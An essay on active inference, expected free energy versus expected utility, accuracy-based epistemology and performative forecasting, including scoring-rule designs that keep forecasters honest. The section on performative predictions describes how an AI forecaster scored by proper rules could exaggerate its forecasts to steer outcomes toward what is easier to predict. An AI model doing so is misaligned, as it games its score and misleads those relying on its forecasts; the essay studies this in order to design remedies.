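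The two ways of splitting G agree here because the preferences are about observations. Many versions of the theory define preferences over hidden states instead, so that the agent prefers, for example, being well nourished to seeing food. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) shows that practical value and information gain then give only a lower bound on G. The agent still avoids ambiguity, which the paper compares to people who have lost their keys at night looking first under the streetlight, where they can at least tell whether the keys are there.

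### Three agents in a maze

In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) tested what each part of expected free energy contributes. A simulated mouse starts in the centre of a T-shaped maze. The left or right arm contains cheese, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse can move twice, and once it enters the left or right arm it can't leave. Its log preferences, before rescaling, are 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for choosing the wrong arm and 0 for anything else.

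Over 50 trials, the agent that minimised expected free energy always went to the cue and then to the cheese. An agent that maximised information gain also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the centre, since it had nothing left to learn. The agent that maximised expected utility went to the cue about half the time. Otherwise it waited in the centre, and might then try either arm or go to the cue too late to use it. Sajid and colleagues scored 5 points for reaching the cheese by way of the cue, 10 for going straight to it and −10 for a wrong arm. The active inference agent had the highest total score.

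The cheese was in the left arm in 46 of the 50 trials, so a simulated mouse that always ran left would have earned about 400 points, while one that always checked the cue could have earned at most 250. The mice couldn't discover this because Sajid and colleagues had removed their ability to learn from earlier trials.

According to Sajid and colleagues, the utility maximiser is indifferent between visiting the cue and staying put because it doesn't care about information. Kuhn (2025) argues in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* that an ordinary utility maximiser would visit the cue. If the cheese is worth 1 and the wrong arm −1, the expected utility is 0 for guessing and 1 for looking at the cue first.

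The discrepancy comes from the plans the simulated mouse could consider. All ten were fixed sequences, such as "cue, then left" or "cue, then right". From the centre, each of these has an even chance of success and an expected utility of 0, the same as doing nothing. The ten didn't include "cue, then whichever arm it indicates". If the cue is always correct and the cheese turns up 98% of the time in the arm it indicates, that plan has an expected utility of 5.76. In the lever example, too, a utility maximiser is indifferent between the first two plans in the table but strongly prefers the third.

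*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) calls a fixed sequence of actions a plan and a rule for responding to states a policy. Economists and game theorists normally let a utility maximiser choose among policies, so the simulation put the theory's rival at an unusual disadvantage.

### Is expected utility a special case?

Richard Ngo and others have claimed that maximising expected utility is a special case of active inference. Dropping the information gain from G leaves −E[log C(o)], and minimising this is the same as maximising expected utility with log C as the utility function. Dropping the preferences instead leaves an agent that only gathers information, like a scientist choosing the most informative experiment. Sajid and colleagues describe active inference as the sum of expected utility and information gain.

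This is correct as a statement about formulas, but it doesn't follow that a utility maximiser ignores information. It values information that will improve its later choices, whereas the extra term in G rewards information whether or not the agent can use it. With the preferences in the lever example, an active inference agent would give up about 32 percentage points of its chance of food to learn the answer to a question that had two equally likely answers and no bearing on food, while a utility maximiser would give up none.

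The information term helps an agent that can only compare fixed plans. In the table, it makes "read the note, then press left" better than pressing at once, so the agent reads the note. When the agent then plans again, it follows the note because it now knows which lever is better. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, finds more generally that expected free energy approximates the best reward-seeking policy through the value of information. On this reading, the term is a useful substitute for working out in advance how the agent would respond to everything it might learn.

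*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) considers agents in a partly hidden environment with known dynamics. It proves that when preferences become so sharp that they outweigh everything else, standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but not further. The standard scheme therefore contains expected utility maximisation as a special case only for agents that plan a single step ahead. A recursive version, in which the agent also considers what it will come to believe, maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

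Kuhn also considers a maze in which the mouse can correct a mistake. Over two moves, guessing earns 2 or 0 with equal probability, while checking the cue first always earns 1. A mouse whose utility equals its reward is indifferent, as Da Costa and colleagues found. If its utility is the square root of its reward, guessing has an expected utility of about 0.71 and checking has a utility of 1, so it checks the cue. Economists have long used curved utility functions like this to describe caution.

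In Kuhn's example, a paraglider can attempt a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre one with a 40% chance. A cautious utility maximiser chooses the lower mountain. The active inference agent is indifferent, but only because Kuhn makes its log preference proportional to height. If the log preference were proportional to the square root of height, the active inference agent would choose the lower mountain too. Each theory can represent caution with the right function, so the example doesn't favour either.

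Kuhn finds a closer match when thinking is penalised. An agent that maximises utility minus a penalty for each departure from its default behaviour acts exactly like an active inference agent if it can see the state of the world, and slightly differently if it can't.

### Where expected free energy comes from

Active inference appeals partly because one principle seems to explain both perception and curiosity. Roughly, the argument is that an agent minimises free energy in everything it does, including choosing plans, so it must expect to follow plans that will keep its free energy low. This justifies minimising expected free energy (G) only if G is the free energy of the future, and Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) that it isn't.

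Variational free energy can be written as

F = D(q‖p(s)) − Σ q(s) log p(o | s).

The first term, called complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from its prior beliefs. When the forecaster sees the barometer fall and raises her probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the complexity is 0.116. Averaged over both readings, it is 0.147, which equals the information she expects to gain by looking. In perception, complexity is a penalty that must be offset by a better fit to the observation, whereas expected free energy treats the same quantity as a benefit.

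Millidge and colleagues extend the variational free energy, F, to future observations without changing its form and call the result the free energy of the future. It equals the expected free energy, G, plus the expected information gain. They conclude that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would try to get what it wants while learning as little as possible, and that minimising G produces curiosity only because G is defined with the information gain subtracted.

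Their claim that the free energy of the future discourages learning depends on how we write the agent's preferences, since they write them differently for each of the two quantities. If the preferences are about observations alone, as with the levers, the free energy of the future is just −E[log C(o)], which neither rewards nor penalises information. The main criticism still holds, because the reward for information has to come from somewhere else. The lever table also illustrates their point that G is not a reliable guide to future surprise. Reading the note and then pressing left regardless of its contents has an expected free energy 0.5 lower than pressing at once, but the expected surprise, measured by the agent's preferences, is 1.204 in both cases.

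Karl Friston offered a different derivation in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), which presents expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprise of an agent's future states. The derivation applies to systems that settle into a steady pattern of exchange with their surroundings. Millidge and colleagues respond that we still need a reason to treat the physical quantity behind the derivation as an objective.

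"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" favours an objective based on the divergence between the agent's predictions and its desires over states and observations together. This objective also rewards information gain, and it becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made its observation. It is a more natural foundation than the expected free energy, G, but it assumes that agents try to make the world match their desires instead of deriving this from perception.

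In 2025 several researchers tried again to derive planning from a single objective. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) keeps variational free energy as the objective and changes the generative model. It adds a preference distribution and "epistemic priors", which give extra weight to plans that keep many future states open, to states that produce clear observations, and to observations that would teach the agent about its environment. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model then means minimising expected free energy plus a complexity penalty.

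The construction works because free energy contains minus the logarithm of every prior. Adding a prior proportional to exp(X) therefore lowers the free energy by X, whatever X is. De Vries and colleagues choose priors that produce information gain, but the same method could produce any other preference, such as a liking for the colour blue. Their theorem shows that one kind of calculation can handle both perception and planning, which is useful to engineers because an agent can interrupt the calculation at any time and act on the result so far. The theorem doesn't show that an agent that minimises free energy has to be curious.

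It is also odd to call these additions priors. A prior is normally what an agent believes before it starts to reason, but the epistemic priors depend on the conclusions the agent reaches. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) deals with this circularity by rewriting the priors as explicit entropy-based corrections to the objective. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) had taken a similar approach.

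Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues also find that the priors are not enough. Agents that plan by inference are prone to wishful thinking. A gambler who assumes she will be rich, and asks how this probably came about, may conclude that the roulette wheel stopped on her number. Her conclusion is reasonable given the assumption, but it is a terrible reason to bet. The agent needs a further correction so that its plan doesn't rely on luck it can't control. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with both kinds of correction did better than agents that lacked either.

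*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) uses a related design to separate the drive to look at a cue from the ability to make later actions depend on what the agent sees, which the maze simulations had combined. One version of its agent has the drive but not the ability. In the lever example, such an agent would have a reason to read the note but could not plan to follow it.

### A belief that refuses to yield

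In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine instead, the shopper should change what is in the basket and the detective should correct his list. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. We should revise a belief to match the facts, whereas a desire should lead us to change them.

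Active inference seems to treat a prediction, which should match the world, as a goal, which an agent changes the world to match. Suppose a hungry woman with no food at home has a 20% chance of eating tonight if she stays in and an 80% chance if she goes to a shop. If her goal is a forecast that she has a 90% chance of eating, she misjudges her chances and loses her reason to go out, because she expects to eat anyway. To see why she should go to the shop, she has to compare the 20% chance with the 80% chance, and neither is her goal.

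If an agent keeps a preference distribution separate from her beliefs, that distribution works as a utility function, because it ranks outcomes, guides her choices and doesn't change when she finds the cupboard empty. If it did change with the evidence, she would come to prefer being hungry after a month of hunger.

In "What Do Predictive Coders Want?" (2018), Colin Klein argues that purely predictive theories have no satisfactory account of motivation. He starts from the puzzle of why a creature that wants only to predict its input doesn't seek out a dark room. He allows that the broader free energy principle may escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised description of real creatures.

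Many theorists of active inference already separate an agent's predictions from its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues specify an agent by a prediction model and a preference model, which have to agree only on the parts they share, such as how hidden states produce observations. Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent whose only model is biased towards what it wants would struggle to predict a complicated environment, because the bias would distort the inferences it needs to reach its goal. They therefore give the agent an accurate model and a temporary, biased copy.

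Even if the agent's predictions are about itself, they still depend on its preferences. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), planning arises from a prior belief that the agent will follow paths with low expected free energy (G). The hungry woman could believe that she does whatever is likely to get her fed, and she might well be right. But she can't work out which path that is without the preference distribution inside G, so she must already have a preference before she can predict what she will do.

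### Turning down the evidence

Another reply relies on precision, which determines how much weight an agent gives to its prediction and to its senses when they conflict. On the standard account, when a person reaches for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of an outstretched arm and briefly gives little weight to sensations that contradict the prediction. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the senses, the brain's combined estimate puts the arm nine tenths of the way to the cup while the arm is still resting on the table. Reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match the prediction.

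This is an ingenious account of movement, where the false belief does little harm because it lasts a fraction of a second and soon becomes true. It is a much less attractive account of shopping, because the hungry woman needs an accurate belief about her cupboard until she has filled it. If she gave little weight to the sight of her empty shelves, she would feel sure she had food and stay at home. Precision lets a prediction survive contrary evidence for a while, but it doesn't determine which predictions an agent should protect. An anxious person can hold a prediction of disaster as firmly as a hungry person holds a prediction of eating, without wanting the disaster.

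### Acting to make sense

J. David Velleman developed a more promising way to treat goals as predictions without drawing on neuroscience. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he argues that people want to understand what they are doing, and that they satisfy this desire partly by forming expectations about their own actions and then doing what they expect. He regards an intention as a self-fulfilling belief. The hungry woman expects to go to the shop and would find her own behaviour puzzling if she went to bed instead, so she goes to the shop.

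She has good evidence that she will go, because she knows that expecting to go will help to get her there, so her belief isn't wishful. She can also be perfectly accurate about her cupboard, the shop's opening hours and her chances of eating. The account avoids the conflict between belief and desire, but only by limiting self-fulfilling predictions to things within her control, which include going to the shop but not whether there is bread on the shelf.

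Michael Bratman doubts that intentions are beliefs of this kind. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he imagines someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but does not believe that he will, because he knows he is absent-minded and may cycle straight past. Velleman could reply that the cyclist merely has a goal, and that a full intention requires confidence. This reply preserves the definition, but the goal still seems to play most of the role of an intention, since it can lead him to clear space in his bag and choose the road past the shop.

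Bratman's later essay "Intention, Belief, Practical, Theoretical" (2009) raises a different problem. Suppose a woman intends to visit her sister and knows that she must decide to buy a train ticket. She hasn't decided to, but mistakenly believes she has. Her beliefs satisfy the requirement that her picture of herself be coherent, yet she is failing to intend what her plan requires. A defender of that requirement could add that her beliefs must also be accurate. But she could correct the false belief by admitting that she hasn't decided, and she would still have no ticket.

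Velleman doesn't try to replace desire with prediction. On his view, going to the shop makes sense to the woman because she is hungry, and he needs her hunger to explain why she expects to go there and not to bed. If she reliably does whatever she predicts, then whether she predicts "I will go to the shop" or "I will go to bed", her prediction will come true and get the best possible log score of 0, so a concern for accuracy would give her no reason to prefer either.

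## When the agent can change the outcome it is scored on

The hungry woman keeps her predictions accurate by acting on them. In other cases, a person can improve her accuracy only by disbelieving what is plainly in front of her. In one that Hilary Greaves described in 2013, Emily is walking through a garden of mind-reading imps and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out to play, where x is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. Each of the ten therefore has an even chance of coming out if she is certain of what she sees, but will definitely come out if her credence is 0.

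Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate how accurate she can expect to be under the Brier score. Suppose her credence that each of the ten will come out matches the chance that they will. Her expected penalty, added up over all eleven children, is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

If she believes that the child she sees is there, this is 2.5. If she denies it, this is 1, because she is completely wrong about that child and completely right about the other ten.

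Under the log score, she can still improve her expected score by believing against her evidence. A credence of 0 that the child is on the grass would incur an infinite penalty, but a credence of about 0.06 gives an expected log penalty of 4.16, compared with 6.93 if she is certain the child is there. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, we can construct a case in which believing against the evidence in this way improves the expected score.

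### Judging states and judging acts

Konek and Levinstein reply that adopting a credence and having one need different standards. Adopting a credence is an act, and an act is good to the extent that it brings about what the agent wants, so if Emily wants only accuracy, she should take the bribe if she can. Having a credence is a state, which is good to the extent that the credence fits the world, whatever its effects.

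Suppose Emily has taken the bribe and all ten children have come out. Her penalty is 1, and someone who believed in all eleven children would have a penalty of 0. Emily can see that those beliefs fit the world better than hers, even though the ten might have stayed indoors if she had adopted them. If she had believed what she saw instead, no other credences would have fitted her situation better. On this account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers another state of belief to her own, or if her evidence requires her to prefer one. Emily is therefore irrational if she takes the bribe.

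The appeal to evidence is essential because, if we calculate with her own credences after she has taken the bribe, she expects a penalty of 0 and has no complaint. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy using the chances she knows about, even where her credences differ from them. They defend this requirement with an accuracy argument about estimates, but concede that it would give the wrong answer if the imps rewarded her for false beliefs about the chances themselves.

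They also apply the two standards to other cases from Greaves. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Alice has an insecure boss, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. In a variant, the boss will certainly promote her if her credence is below one half and certainly won't otherwise.

| Case | Credence with the lowest expected Brier penalty | Credences that match the resulting chance |
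|---|---|---|
| Emily, about the child she sees | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice, in the variant | 0.5 | None |

In the variant, Alice is irrational whatever she believes. Konek and Levinstein accept this and blame her circumstances.

Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* draws a less comfortable conclusion from a case like Bob's. A yoga student learns from her perfectly reliable teacher that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will do it. Before the lesson, her credence in success, conditional on this information, was 0.5, so if she conditionalises, her credence is now 0.5 and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she makes herself certain of success or certain of failure, her penalty will be 0. But the teacher's information favours neither outcome, so it is hard to see why she should be certain of either.

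Greaves and Wallace's theorem about conditionalising weights the possible outcomes by credences that stay the same whichever new credence the student considers, so the case is not a counterexample to it. On this calculation, certainty of success has an expected penalty of 0.5, even though she knows that the penalty would be 0 if she became certain. The quantity in the theorem measures how close a set of numbers is to the truth, even in possible worlds where nobody has those numbers as credences. Carr concludes that it can't be the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs.

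The dominance argument for coherence has the same problem. Suppose the student will succeed if and only if her credence in success is at most 0.5. If she has a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, she will succeed and have a total penalty of 0.25. With coherent credences, her penalty would be at least 0.5. Michael Caie has used cases like this to argue that incoherence can be rational. The dominance theorem still applies to her, since credences of 0.75 and 0.25 are closer to the truth than hers whether she succeeds or fails. But if she adopted them, she would fail, and her penalty would be 1.125.

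Carr says that accuracy-first philosophers who take the effects of beliefs into account can say that rational belief aims at accuracy, but must give up conditionalisation and coherence as general requirements. They can keep the requirements by ignoring those effects, but then they can't explain them by saying that rational belief aims at accuracy. She prefers to keep the requirements, but thinks philosophers then need to give a new reason to care about the quantities in the theorems. Carr (2019) again finds that only decision rules that ignore the effects of beliefs vindicate the accuracy arguments.

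Konek and Levinstein's standard of fit could provide such a reason. It works well for Emily, who can see that her credence doesn't match the garden. It is less helpful for the yoga student. If she leaps from 0.5 to certainty, her new credence will match the chance and so meet the standard, and her only fault will be in how she reached it.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, traces the trouble to the idea that we can work out what people ought to believe from the value of being in certain states of mind. Just as an ethical theory that adds up everyone's pleasure may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others, a theory that adds up accuracy may sacrifice one true belief for the benefit of ten, as it does with Emily. The analogy doesn't extend to Bob or the yoga student, who have only one proposition at stake. But Carr also describes a single-belief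 case of Berker's, in which a patient will recover if she believes that she will, although 80% of people with her illness don't recover. Her belief would be correct, but it seems odd to say that her evidence requires it.

### Acting for the sake of accuracy

Konek and Levinstein defend accuracy as a standard for beliefs by denying that it has any special authority over acts, so someone who holds that accuracy governs action can't use their reply. They point out that any act can be evaluated by the accuracy it would produce, including building a particle collider, reading a sister's diary or choosing a breakfast cereal. They consider this evaluation, on which Emily should take the bribe, to be practical even for a person who cares only about accuracy.

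If the agent first formed beliefs that fit the world and then acted to improve its score, as a defender could suggest, Emily would know that there was a child in front of her but would start looking for a way to stop believing it.

The defender could instead require the agent to pursue accuracy by fitting its beliefs to the world, without changing the world to fit them. Konek and Levinstein compare this with choosing a birthday present. A man who wants his gift to match his partner's desires could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, but we would expect him to find out what she already wants. But the score doesn't include this restriction, and an agent that followed it would have no reason to do anything except gather evidence. The agent described by Lee and colleagues violates the restriction, because it brings about outcomes that suit a fixed distribution.

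### Forecasts that affect what they forecast

In the imps' garden a private belief changes the world, but more often a public forecast does. Suppose a newspaper's forecaster announces that a bank will suffer a run with probability q. Some depositors read the paper, so the chance of a run becomes 0.3 + 0.5q. An announcement is self-consistent if it equals the chance of a run that results from it. The only such announcement is q = 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

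| Announced probability | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log score | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.673 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | −0.653 | 0.230 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | −0.638 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −∞ | 0.200 |

Under the log score, the forecaster does best by announcing about 0.82, although the chance of a run is then only 0.71. Under the Brier score, she does best by announcing that a run is certain, although the chance is then only 0.8. In both cases she exaggerates because a more likely run is easier to predict, which improves her expected score more than misstating the chance worsens it.

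In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in general. They call a forecast performative if it can influence its own outcome. They are interested in AI systems that would make forecasts without pursuing goals of their own, but their results apply equally to human experts.

With two outcomes, calculus shows how large the exaggeration will be. Let f(q) be the chance that results from announcing q, and let G be the convex function behind the scoring rule. If the best announcement is short of certainty, it satisfies

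q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

The left-hand side is the error in the forecast. On the right, f′(q) is the forecaster's influence, G′(q) is the rate at which the expected score of an honest forecast rises as the event becomes more likely, and G″(q) measures how heavily the rule penalises small errors. At a forecast of 0.82 under the log score, the influence is 0.5, G′ is 1.52 and G″ is 6.78, which gives an error of 0.11.

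An influential forecaster will therefore be honest only in special cases, such as when G′ is zero at the self-consistent forecast. For the log and Brier scores, G′ is zero at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability one no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best score.

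Simulations with five possible outcomes and the Brier score used 948 randomly generated responses. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chances, each treated as a list of probabilities, averaged 0.10. The best-scoring forecast's distance from the self-consistent forecast averaged 0.15. These figures come from a toy model, but they suggest that the problem doesn't depend on carefully chosen examples.

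When the outcome responds to the forecast, more than one forecast can be self-consistent. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An honest forecaster has the same expected log score at 0.1 and 0.9, so accuracy gives her no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably fail. If she is free to exaggerate, she maximises her expected score by announcing a probability of about 0.97, which gives the bank a 94% chance of a run. She does this only because, with this particular response, a near-certain run is slightly easier to forecast than near-certain survival.

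### Making the forecaster honest again

Given this formula, one way to limit the error is to choose a scoring rule for which G′/G″ is always small. If G(q) is exp(Kq), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so we can make the error as small as we like by increasing K. For a forecaster with an influence of one half, a K of 50 limits the error to one percentage point. In the first bank example she would announce 0.62, and the chance of a run would be 0.61.

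The drawback is that this rule rewards precision very unevenly. With K at 50, the penalty for a small error is about 4,000 times as large near a probability of two thirds as it is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with two outcomes, any rule that guarantees small errors has this unevenness, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also gives the forecaster a preference about what happens. Since exp(Kq) rises with q, she will favour the highest self-consistent forecast, which in the second bank example means a run. Using exp(−Kq) would make her favour the lowest.

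This repair is impossible with three or more outcomes. For any proper rule, outcomes can depend on the forecast in a way that makes the best-scoring forecast wrong by more than a certain amount. When the forecaster's influence is small, that amount is at least proportional to the influence.

Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper rules can reward manipulation. His model includes both performative forecasts and audits, and he constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in this model.

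Another approach is to change how the forecaster chooses her announcement. Suppose she observes the chance that her last forecast produced and announces it, ignoring the new announcement's effect. In the first bank example, if she starts at 0.5, her next forecasts will be 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, and they will approach 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. A prediction market does too if no trader can move the price much.

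This removes the forecaster's motive to manipulate the outcome, but her forecasts still affect it. In the second bank example, a forecaster who starts at 0.5 will drift down to 0.1, while one who starts at 0.7 will drift up to 0.9, so the bank's survival depends on where she starts. She is honest because she treats the outcome as unaffected by her forecast each time she makes one, whereas an agent that acts to maximise its score would take that effect into account.

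### Forecasts for each possible action

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a government will impose social distancing if and only if the announced chance of an epidemic is above one half, and that distancing will certainly prevent an epidemic that would otherwise occur. A forecast above one half will then be wrong because the government will prevent the epidemic, and any lower forecast will be wrong because the government won't act.

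*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends separate forecasts for what will happen with distancing and without it. The correct forecasts are 0 and 1, whatever the government does after hearing them. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on, and if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

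Even when there is a correct answer, an ordinary proper rule may not give the forecaster a reason to report it. Suppose a farmer will plant whichever crop has the better forecast. Wheat has a 50% chance of a good harvest and barley 25%. If the forecaster reports these chances, the farmer plants wheat and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she instead gives wheat a 20% chance, he plants barley and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Her barley forecast is accurate, and her wheat forecast is never tested because he doesn't plant wheat. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt this example from Othman and Sandholm, prove that when we know little about how people will respond to forecasts, ordinary proper scoring rules can't in general guarantee honest conditional forecasts.

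One of their remedies is to make the forecaster care about the harvest by paying her partly for a good one. Suppose she earns 1 for a good harvest, plus an accuracy bonus of 0.2 times 1 minus her Brier penalty. She then expects 0.65 from the honest forecast and about 0.41 from the false one. The accuracy bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the crops' expected value to the farmer, or it could tempt her to steer him to the more predictable crop. The designer of the payment must therefore know a lower limit on that difference. The farmer must also reliably choose the crop that the forecasts favour. Even then, the scheme rewards an exact forecast only for the crop he plants.

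The other remedy keeps accuracy as the only goal but stops rewarding predictability. If the outcome has chance p, the expected Brier penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and p, plus p(1 − p), which measures the outcome's unpredictability. If we subtract the second part, the bank's forecaster has a penalty of 0 for announcing 0.6 and 0.04 for announcing certainty, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If several forecasts are self-consistent, each has a penalty of 0, so she has no reason to prefer one to another.

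Whoever pays her doesn't know p, but can estimate the squared error from repeated outcomes. If an event occurs in a fraction m of n independent cases, Boeken and colleagues' estimate is

(m − q)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared error exactly, even when n is 2. But it needs at least two outcomes produced under the same conditions for each action that occurs, so it can't be used to score a forecast of a single election or the failure of a particular bank.

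Boeken and colleagues also discuss two proposals by other researchers. Yiling Chen and colleagues give more weight to scores for actions that were unlikely to be taken. The farmer would then have to plant what looks like the worse crop some of the time, and someone would have to know or estimate how often. Rubi Hudson has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, so a forecaster who makes the outcome easier to predict helps her rivals as well as herself.

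### The dark room

The forecaster who steered the farmer towards barley was looking for an easily predicted outcome. An agent that could choose its surroundings could do the same on a larger scale. Once its forecasts are accurate, it can raise its expected log score only by reducing the entropy of what happens to it, so it should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Animals don't generally behave this way, which critics of active inference raise as an objection.

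Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, replies that an observation is surprising only relative to a model. A dark room has low entropy, but an animal that expects varied surroundings will find it very surprising and leave.

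Suppose a mouse can spend the night in an empty burrow, where it will find no food, or in a field, where it will find food half the time. With an accurate forecast for each place, its expected surprise is 0 in the burrow and 0.693 in the field. If it aims only to minimise expected surprise, it will stay in the burrow and starve. Curiosity might draw it into the field for a while, but not after it has learned that food turns up there at random half the time.

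If the mouse has a built-in expectation of finding food with probability 0.9 in either place, its surprise is 2.303 in the burrow and its expected surprise is 1.204 in the field, so it goes to the field. If the built-in probability is 0.1, its surprise in the burrow falls to 0.105 while its expected surprise in the field stays at 1.204, so it stays in the burrow. Neither 0.9 nor 0.1 is a forecast for either place. The mouse knows the same things about the two places in both cases, and the built-in probability determines where it goes.

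Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone (2020) object in *The Dark Room Problem* that this solution is too easy. If a theorist can give an animal whatever expectation would explain its behaviour, then saying that the mouse expects food may be just another way of saying that it wants food. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that optimistic expectations are part of how living things survive. An animal expects to be in the conditions it needs, and acts to bring them about.

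That account of the mouse is coherent, but the 0.9 functions as a practical preference. A defender could try to avoid this conclusion by treating the 0.9 as a record of the past. Mice that lived long enough to breed found food on most nights, so the expectation might be accurate about the mouse's ancestors even if it is too optimistic about the field.

But most of those ancestors probably also had fleas. If built-in expectations recorded how often things happened to the ancestors, the mouse would expect fleas too, and a clean coat would surprise it and give it a reason to go and find some. To explain why it doesn't, the defender has to say that the expectations that guide action include food but not fleas, although both were common. Natural selection could explain the difference, because mice that sought out fleas would probably leave fewer offspring. The mouse would then expect food because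 of what that expectation leads it to do, not because the expectation is accurate.

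## Which questions an accuracy maximiser would care about

A forecaster who can't influence the weather can still choose what to forecast, and this choice can improve her score more than anything she learns. Scoring rules measure the accuracy of answers to a list of questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a person's agenda, and the theorems take the agenda as given. Talbot observes in *Repugnant Accuracy* that accuracy-first proofs often compare only people who have credences in exactly the same propositions. An agent that pursued accuracy for its own sake would also have to choose its agenda.

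### Longer lists and shorter ones

Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.9 in her answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 on each, or 0.9 in total. Someone with no credences has a penalty of 0. If the score consists only of penalties, an agent that can choose which questions to have credences about does best by choosing none. The same is true of the log score, because it is never above 0.

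The obvious remedy is to add a constant for every question on the agenda. If each question scores 0.25 minus the Brier penalty, a credence of one half scores 0 and the physicist expects a total of 1.6 from her ten questions. The rule is still strictly proper because the constant doesn't affect which credence is best, so strict propriety gives no reason to prefer one constant over another. But the choice affects which questions are worth having an opinion on. With a constant of 0.25, a person expects to gain from any question on which her credence differs from one half. With a constant of 0.1, she expects to gain only if her credence is above about 0.89 or below about 0.11.

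If the constant is 0.25, the neighbour can overtake the physicist by counting the blades of grass in squares of his lawn. He scores 0.25 for each square by becoming certain whether the number of blades is odd or even, so he has 1.75 after seven squares.

Talbot develops the same problem into an epistemic version of Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", in which a large enough population of people with barely tolerable lives counts as better than a smaller, flourishing one. He imagines one person who is nearly certain of all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire. Another has only the faintest inkling of whether there is a particle at each of a vast number of arbitrary places and times. If the wisdom consists of a million truths held with certainty, the first person scores 250,000. A credence of 0.501 in a truth scores about 0.001, so 251 million faint inklings about particles would score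 more. Talbot thinks the inklings are obviously not better, and that a measure that ranks them higher does not measure anything of real value.

Averaging the scores avoids this result but rewards people for dropping hard questions. If the physicist also knows ten sums for certain, her average penalty is 0.045, and she could reduce it to 0 by forgetting her physics. As Talbot points out, someone who is certain of one truth and has no other opinions has as good an average as someone who knows everything.

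Averaging causes another problem when the number of things to average depends on the facts. Pruss (2025) considers someone who wants to raise the average epistemic utility of everybody. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that a distant planet has as many inhabitants as Earth. If it does, her own accuracy affects the average half as much, so under any strictly proper rule she does best to lower her credence to 1/3. If she repeats the calculation, she will move to 1/5, then to 1/9, and so on towards 0. Pruss calls this absurd and concludes that we shouldn't average epistemic utilities across people. Averaging over one person's questions can have the same fault. A biologist who would acquire thousands of new questions if she found life on Mars would have a reason to doubt that it was there.

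### Weighting the questions

Most people would say that physics matters more than grass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a true belief about fundamental physics scores 10 and a false one scores −20, while a true belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park scores 1 and a false one scores −2. Someone who maximises her expected score will believe a proposition of either kind when her credence in it is above two thirds, so the weights change how much the answer is worth without changing the standard of evidence. They don't remove the incentive to count grass, since eleven true beliefs about the lawn still score more than one about physics.

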